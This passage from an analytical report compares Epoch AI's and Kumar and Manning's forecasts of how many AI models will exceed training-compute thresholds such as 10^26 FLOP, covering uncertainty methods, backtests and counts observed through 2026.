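Treating the middle band as an overall 80% interval would be overconfident in every row, and wrong more often than right in two of them. The range from the bottom of the lowest band to the top of the highest, 74 to 654, is too wide for an 80% interval because it has a 93% to 97% chance of containing the count.

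Even these figures hold only if one of the three scenarios comes true exactly, because Epoch AI's bands include no uncertainty about investment. Investment in 2030 could easily be $80 billion, which is not in any of the scenarios.

Climate researchers have the same problem with emissions scenarios. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) divides uncertainty into natural variability, differences between climate models and differences between scenarios. It calculates the last part as a plain variance across four scenarios, which in effect gives each a probability of one quarter. Equal probabilities are convenient, but they affect the result. In the invented example, they make the variance between scenarios three times as large as in the top row of the table.

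*Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* (O'Neill, 2003) reviews an old dispute over whether scenarios should have probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published emissions scenarios and declined to judge which were more likely. Critics argued that experts should estimate the probabilities, because policymakers would otherwise make their own guesses with less knowledge. Defenders replied that nobody could meaningfully estimate how population, economic growth and technology would interact over a century, and that assigning probabilities would hide the uncertainty. Other researchers soon gave every scenario the same probability anyway, which tends to support the critics.

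O'Neill proposed a compromise that leaves the scenarios without probabilities but uses probabilities within each one. It is easier to judge how fast an economy might grow once a scenario specifies whether trade is opening up or closing down. Epoch AI's projection has much the same structure.

In *Uncertainty Ranges for the IPCC SRES Scenarios*, a later application to an energy model, van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues went further by letting the distributions of some inputs depend on the scenario. They gave fossil fuel resources the same distribution in every scenario, as Epoch AI does with price-performance, but gave economic growth a range of 2.4% to 3.2% a year in a fast-growing, globalized world and 1.0% to 1.5% in a fragmented one. Epoch AI could likewise give investment a different range in each scenario, for example $15 billion to $60 billion in the conservative one.

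Van Vuuren and colleagues found that emissions were uncertain by about 40% within each scenario. The most important inputs also differed between scenarios, which a single ranking for all of them would have hidden. Population mattered more in the fragmented world, while preferences for particular fuels mattered more in the sustainability-focused one.

### What a joint simulation covers

Kumar and Manning base their main forecast on 1,000 simulation runs rather than on scenarios. Each run draws the growth of AI compute, the largest-run share L and the allocation exponent k together. The growth rate is centred on 4.1-fold a year with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 90% of the draws fall between about 3.3 and 4.9. L ranges from 5% to 50%, with a median of about 16%, and k is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting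 counts.

Epoch AI's bands depend on choosing a scenario first, because its simulation holds investment and the number of models fixed. This interval doesn't depend on a scenario, so a narrower band from Epoch AI wouldn't be evidence of a more certain forecast.

But the joint simulation also takes some things as given. The share of compute that goes to training follows a set path, 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with much higher shares from another Epoch AI model, 90% in 2025 and 70% afterwards. They also reran it with lower values of k. Both changes move the whole interval for the cumulative count above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028:

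| Assumption | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Higher training share | 132 | 221 | 380 |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 205 | 359 | 637 |

The median with the lower k can exceed the baseline's upper limit because the baseline simulation never draws a k below 0.9. An interval covers only the assumptions the forecaster varied, over the ranges they chose.

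Kumar and Manning took the baseline range for k from the notable models of 2017 to 2023, and lowering k roughly corrects for the small models missing from that dataset. They acknowledge that their intervals don't include this uncertainty, but suggest that using the full interval gives some protection against it. That is reasonable at 10^26 FLOP, where the median with the lower k is 113, within the baseline interval of 45 to 148. At 10^25 FLOP, using the full interval doesn't give enough protection.

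A forecaster who takes the correction seriously could give it a probability and combine the two forecasts. If the lower k has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the upper limit at 10^25 FLOP rises from 306 to roughly 390 models. At one in four, it rises to about 490. Both estimates assume that each forecast is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The lower limit hardly moves in either case, so a regulator would mainly need to prepare for more models.

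### When fixing is safe

Fixing an input at a single number is safe if its total index is small. If a forecaster picks the number at random from the input's distribution, the mean squared error is, on average, twice the total index multiplied by the forecast's variance (Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith, *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*, 2017). A central value usually does better, but *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) shows that any approximation that leaves out the input has a mean squared error of at least the total index times the variance.

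In the invented example, the fixed inputs have a total index of 20%. Replacing them with single numbers would therefore cause a typical error of at least 74 models (the square root of 5,500), or about 105 if the forecaster picked the numbers at random. Both errors are large for a forecast with a mean of 250. If the total index were 1%, the minimum typical error would be about 17 models, which a regulator could probably accept.

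Interactions between the inputs should also be weak, because they can concentrate the error in one scenario. In the example, the fixed inputs cause a standard deviation of 20 models in the low scenario and 120 in the high one. Replacing them with single numbers would do little harm in the low scenario but would hide a large uncertainty in the high one, where a regulator most needs to know about it.

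Finally, the input should stay unimportant at every threshold and in every year of interest. Shares of the variance can be misleading because the total changes over time. Alexanderian and colleagues give the example of a vibrating object that gradually comes to rest. The strength of the damping seems to become more influential over time, but largely because the total variance shrinks.

In compute forecasts, the total variance grows, which has the opposite effect. If investment and price-performance are the only uncertain inputs, then under the ranges worked out earlier, price-performance accounts for 85% of the log-variance of the largest run at the start of 2026, but only 30% at the start of 2030. Its share falls even though its own log-variance doubles, because the uncertainty in investment grows much faster. Alexanderian and colleagues recommend adding up each input's variance over the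 whole period before calculating the shares. For the five yearly values from 2026 to 2030, price-performance then accounts for 42%, which is too much to ignore.

Using the same distribution for an input in every scenario, as Epoch AI does, is less risky than fixing the input at a single number. If price-performance matters more at a high threshold, the bands there widen without any change to the method. This approach requires the input to have the same distribution in every scenario, which is only roughly true of run duration. The best run length is about 8.6 months with a flat budget but 6.5 months with one that triples every year, so runs might be longer in the conservative scenario, which would slightly narrow the gap in compute between the scenarios. Run length differs by only a factor of 1.3, compared with 33 for investment, so a shared distribution is a reasonable simplification.

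A forecaster should reconsider which inputs to fix when:

- **the threshold is close to the frontier**, where price-performance can decide whether any model passes;
- **the forecast covers only the next year or so**, before the investment scenarios have moved far apart;
- **new evidence narrows the range for investment**, since price-performance matters just as much if investment spans only a factor of ten;
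- **the inputs start to move together**, for example because heavy spending drives up chip prices.

For annual counts at a threshold set relative to the largest run, single numbers for price-performance and duration are enough in Epoch AI's projection.

### Readable scenarios and complete simulations

Readers can trace a scenario's count back to a few assumptions, such as stalled investment. A joint simulation gives an overall range, but a high count could come from fast growth, a low L or both.

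Central banks face a similar choice. In his 2024 review for the Bank of England, Ben Bernanke recommended supplementing the central forecast with more alternative scenarios, which are forecasts based on different assumptions. According to Aikman and Barwell (2026), in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, he also advised the bank to retire its "fan chart", which shows bands of probability around the central forecast.

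Scenarios also make it easier to keep the inputs consistent. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that drawing inputs independently can produce combinations that don't make sense. In a compute forecast, independent draws could pair a very expensive largest run with a very large number of models close to it in compute, and together these would need more electricity than the world could supply. Epoch AI could check three scenarios against power forecasts and adjust them by hand. A joint simulation would need a rule for rejecting or correcting such draws.

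A joint simulation gives a range with a stated probability, something three scenarios can't provide, however carefully a forecaster chooses them.

Forecasters can get most of both advantages by running the joint simulation first and sorting its results into scenarios afterwards. Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2003), in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, did this with 2,000 simulated futures for the world's population. They divided the futures into equal thirds by fertility, and also into thirds by life expectancy. With life expectancy in the middle third, the results for 2050 were:

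| Fertility | Median population | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 7.7 billion | 7.0 to 8.3 billion |
| Highest third | 10.0 billion | 9.0 to 10.9 billion |

Each fertility group contains a third of the simulated futures, so its probability is one third and needs no separate judgement. The groups also test sensitivity. Going from low to high fertility added 2.3 billion people, while going from low to high life expectancy, with fertility in the middle third, added 0.9 billion.

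Kumar and Manning could sort their existing 1,000 runs in the same way, for example by compute growth and L. Epoch AI would first need probability distributions for its three scenario inputs. The staff forecasts from March 2025 already give percentiles for two of them, investment and the number of models near the largest run.

Correlations between the inputs would be harder to estimate, and they affect the result. If each scenario input has a one-in-ten chance of being at or below its conservative value, the chance that all three are that low is one in a thousand if the inputs are independent, but one in ten if they always move together.

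## How have the projections fared so far?

In autumn 2025, Epoch AI's published estimates supported a count of two to four models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had projected about 10 by the end of 2025, and Kumar and Manning had projected 7. Any large models from the last months of the year would narrow the gap. The gap is also hard to measure because several models are too close to the threshold for outsiders to tell which side they are on.

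### The forecasters' own checks

Both groups tested their methods on past data before publishing. Epoch AI fitted its model to data up to a cutoff year, projected forward, and compared the result with the number of new models in 2024. Across the four highest thresholds tested, the projection missed by an average of 5 models with a 2022 cutoff and 8.5 with a 2019 cutoff, before GPT-3.

Whether an error of 5 models is small depends on the threshold. About 20 models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so an error of 5 would be about a quarter of the count. At a threshold that only a handful of models passed, the same error would make the forecast nearly useless.

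This backtest provides almost no evidence about investment, price-performance or run duration, because Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of calculating it from those inputs. Using them would probably have given much the same central forecast, since Epoch AI derived its investment trend from the growth of compute. A proper test would compare each input's projected value with its actual later value, such as the price of the cluster that trained the largest model.

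It is less clear whether the backtest tested the compute distribution. Epoch AI writes in its discussion of limitations that its distribution assumptions held up fairly well in backtesting, but the appendix describes extrapolating the average trend without deriving it from the distribution.

Kumar and Manning checked their forecasting model by retrodiction, running it on the years 2020 to 2023 and comparing its results with the known counts. All 24 observed counts fell inside the 90% intervals. But four of them were zeros at thresholds that no AI model had yet reached, and the rest overlap heavily, since an AI model above 10^25 FLOP also counts towards the total above 10^24.

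The bigger problem is that the parameter ranges came from data for 2017 to 2023, which include the test years. For example, Kumar and Manning set the upper limit of the largest-run share, L, at 50% to accommodate GPT-3, which used about 46% of the training compute in the 2020 data. The test therefore shows that the method can reproduce data they had already seen, whereas an out-of-sample test would use only data from before the period it predicts.

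The medians are more informative than the intervals. For new models within a factor of ten of the largest run, they were often well off:

| Year | Observed | Median retrodiction | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 12 | 5 to 24 |
| 2021 | 19 | 9 | 5 to 34 |
| 2022 | 16 | 9 | 4 to 28 |
| 2023 | 11 | 9 | 5 to 35 |

The observed number of models nearly tripled between 2020 and 2021, while the median fell. So although Kumar and Manning's median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, the workload of a regulator using a relative threshold could still vary from year to year.

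Their comparison for 2024 is a better test, because they left that year out when fitting the model. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year, and Epoch AI had found 24. It is still only a partial test, since they set the largest run of 2024 to the known size of GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But they also reran the forecast with other assumptions, and the same observation can help to choose between them:

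| Assumption | Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 23 (18 to 27) |
| Slower compute growth | 20 (15 to 24) |
| Faster compute growth | 26 (22 to 31) |
| Larger share of compute for training | 46 (36 to 54) |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 19 (15 to 23) |

The observed count of 24 is about half of what the larger training share predicts, which is good evidence against a share as high as 90% in 2024. (The paper prints the same figures for the larger share and for the milder change in k. They almost certainly belong to the larger share, because lowering k further reduces the 2024 count.) The test can't distinguish between the growth rates, and it is a weak test of k, which has little effect this close to the frontier.

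### Forecasts and counts since 2025

At 10^26 FLOP, the two groups made similar forecasts for the first two years:

| Cumulative models above 10^26 FLOP | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median scenario | about 10 | about 30 |
| Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive | | about 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) |

The published counts end well before the second date. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited estimates that two public models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP also had two with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Grok 4 followed in July, at about 5 × 10^26. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts still put only a few models above the 10^26 threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI,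 and expected other large developers to cross it soon.

At 10^25 FLOP, the outcome looks closer to the forecast. The count of models above this threshold was 24 at the end of 2024, 30 in April 2025 and 33 in mid-2025. Another nine models in the second half of 2025, the same increase as in the first half, would have brought it to 42, near Kumar and Manning's median of 45. That extrapolation is crude, but one or two doubtful models affect the comparison less at a lower threshold.

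The largest known run has grown more slowly than Epoch AI projected. The middle of its ranges implies a largest run of about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025, close to Grok-3, and 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2026. Grok 4, the largest known run by then, was 3.6 times smaller, which puts the frontier about a year behind the projection. The size of xAI's largest run was also disputed. Transformer reported suggestions that the company had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but called them dubious because other estimates were closer to 10^26.

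Grok 4 may no longer be the largest known training run. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists it as the largest, but that entry could be out of date. The same summary, which includes polling data from July 2026, puts the largest data center at the computing power of 700,000 H100s, whereas Epoch AI's trends page from November 2026 lists one more than twice as big.

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly also OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If that is right, the frontier was still at least half a year behind Epoch AI's projection, which reached that level in about September 2025. If the compute of the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, in line with the average since 2020, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

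### Estimates that decide the count

Developers now publish fewer details about training, so Epoch AI has to estimate most of these training compute figures. Its mid-2025 list had 33 models, but it rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of them. Another eight had no estimate and were listed because their performance and their developers' resources suggested more than 10^25 FLOP. A count of only the models with published estimates would miss these eight, and Epoch AI's online explorer omits models without an estimate from its plots.

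Epoch AI estimates some language models' training compute from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each benchmark and takes the median. To check the method, Epoch AI left out known models and estimated their compute in the same way. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

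The errors can also be biased upward. Training methods improve, so a newer model can reach the same score with less compute, and a curve fitted to older models will overestimate its compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way for that reason. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation to answer questions and so may score higher than expected for their training compute.

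Besides the 33 listed models, Epoch AI found 22 that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't confidently rule out. The true count in mid-2025 could therefore have been from 33 to 55, or lower if some listed models didn't belong on the list. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of that year is 32 to 64, so the uncertainty about the mid-2025 count was about two thirds as wide as the uncertainty in the forecast.

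So few models exceed 10^26 FLOP that including or excluding one can noticeably change the count. Epoch AI estimates Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^26, so the model could easily be on either side of the threshold. Excluding it lowers the mid-2025 count from two to one. After Grok 4's release, the count is three with Opus 4 and two without it. The lower limit of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 is three, so the count at that point reaches the interval only if Opus 4 is included.

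GPT-4.5 is another doubtful case, and Epoch AI's own publications conflict on it. The mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-4.5's training cost was slightly below Grok 4's, which was roughly $500 million. Even $200 million, the figure the article uses to illustrate GPT-4.5's pretraining, would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at Grok 4's cost per operation. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so if GPT-4.5 was below the threshold, GPT-5 probably was too.

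Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth are also below 10^26 FLOP, at about 5 × 10^25 each. With GPT-4.5, Opus 4 and the two Grok models, they bring the number of 2025 models with at least a tenth of Grok 4's compute to six. Epoch AI's median scenario has between six and seven for the whole year, so the count already roughly matched the projection by July. Three of the six fall between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so they count as near the frontier but not as above the 10^26 threshold.

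### Variants and unreleased models

Even with perfect compute estimates, there would be some disagreement about what to count. Epoch AI's projection counts each new training run once, however many products the developer builds from it. Its mid-2025 list is also meant to avoid counting fine-tuned versions separately, but it has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch AI believes that o1 and o3 build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If they share GPT-4o's base, all three would count as one under the projection's rule. Grok-3 and Grok 4 would also count as one if xAI trained Grok 4 from Grok-3.

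Further training can also push an existing model over a compute threshold. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests that if GPT-5.5 had not reached 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, its base model would reach it with more training in GPT-5.6. A count of new pretraining runs would leave out such a crossing. California's law would include one at its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because it also counts compute from later training.

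According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the main compute figure for a model in Epoch AI's database includes the compute used to train any pretrained model it builds on, while fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Anyone checking the legal count against the database would have to add the two. Including fine-tuning made little difference when pretraining used about 100 times as much compute as everything after it, but it matters more as developers expand reinforcement learning.

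Unreleased models also complicate the count. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but gave only about 50 partner organizations access, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Epoch AI's dataset can include a model like that because its existence is public. Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models, so they would have to decide whether limited access counts as a release. A model that a company uses only internally and never announces would be missing from both counts.

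By contrast, Epoch AI put Llama 4 Behemoth on the list while Meta was still training it. Forecasters need to use the same rule for which models to include in both the forecast and the outcome, or the difference in rules will account for part of the gap between them.

### Which input was wrong?

If the 2025 count really was low, the likely cause differs between the two forecasts. Kumar and Manning's median corresponds to a largest 2025 run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 was larger than that. With Grok 4's actual size and their central L of about 16%, their method gives about 10 new models above 10^26 FLOP for the year, so the size of the largest run can't explain why the count fell below their forecast. A higher L could explain it, since a count of four would fit an L of about 40%, meaning that one run used a much larger share of the year's training compute than they assumed. If late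 releases brought the count to seven, L would need to be only 23%.

Epoch AI overestimated the largest training run, and the error could have come from its assumptions about investment, price-performance or duration. Price-performance is the least likely source, because chips have improved faster than Epoch AI assumed, which should have made the largest run bigger. Published data can't separate the effects of the other two. A company could reach the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP with a large cluster and a short run or a smaller cluster and a longer one, and developers seldom publish both cluster size and run length.

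A general lack of money is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that OpenAI was already using most of its compute for experiments in 2024. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken a large part of its GPUs away from that work. In Epoch AI's projection, a decision not to start such a run would look like low investment, even though the company had the chips.

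Developers also found new reasoning techniques, which Epoch AI estimates let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the Californian threshold. Neither projection has an input for this kind of progress. A forecaster who lowered investment to correct for the missed count would fit 2025 better but would be wrong about why the projection missed.

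The move away from larger training runs may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were expanding reasoning training tenfold every four months, a pace they couldn't sustain for much more than a year before it used as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected larger training runs to return. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described its next model as "a new pre-train", and Big Technology grouped it with Mythos in a new class of larger models.

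A rough calculation for 2026 applies Kumar and Manning's method to the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest run. It gives about 16 new models above 10^26 FLOP if L is 16%, and about 6 if L is 40%. Adding four from 2025 makes a total of 10 to 20 by the end of 2026, which is below both median forecasts but mostly inside Kumar and Manning's interval of 12 to 38.

A count of about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 would still not show whether growth had stopped or only been delayed. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which investment soon levels off, has about 10 by then, and so would its median scenario if everything in it happened a year late. By the start of 2030, however, the delayed median scenario would have roughly 150 such models and the conservative one 61.
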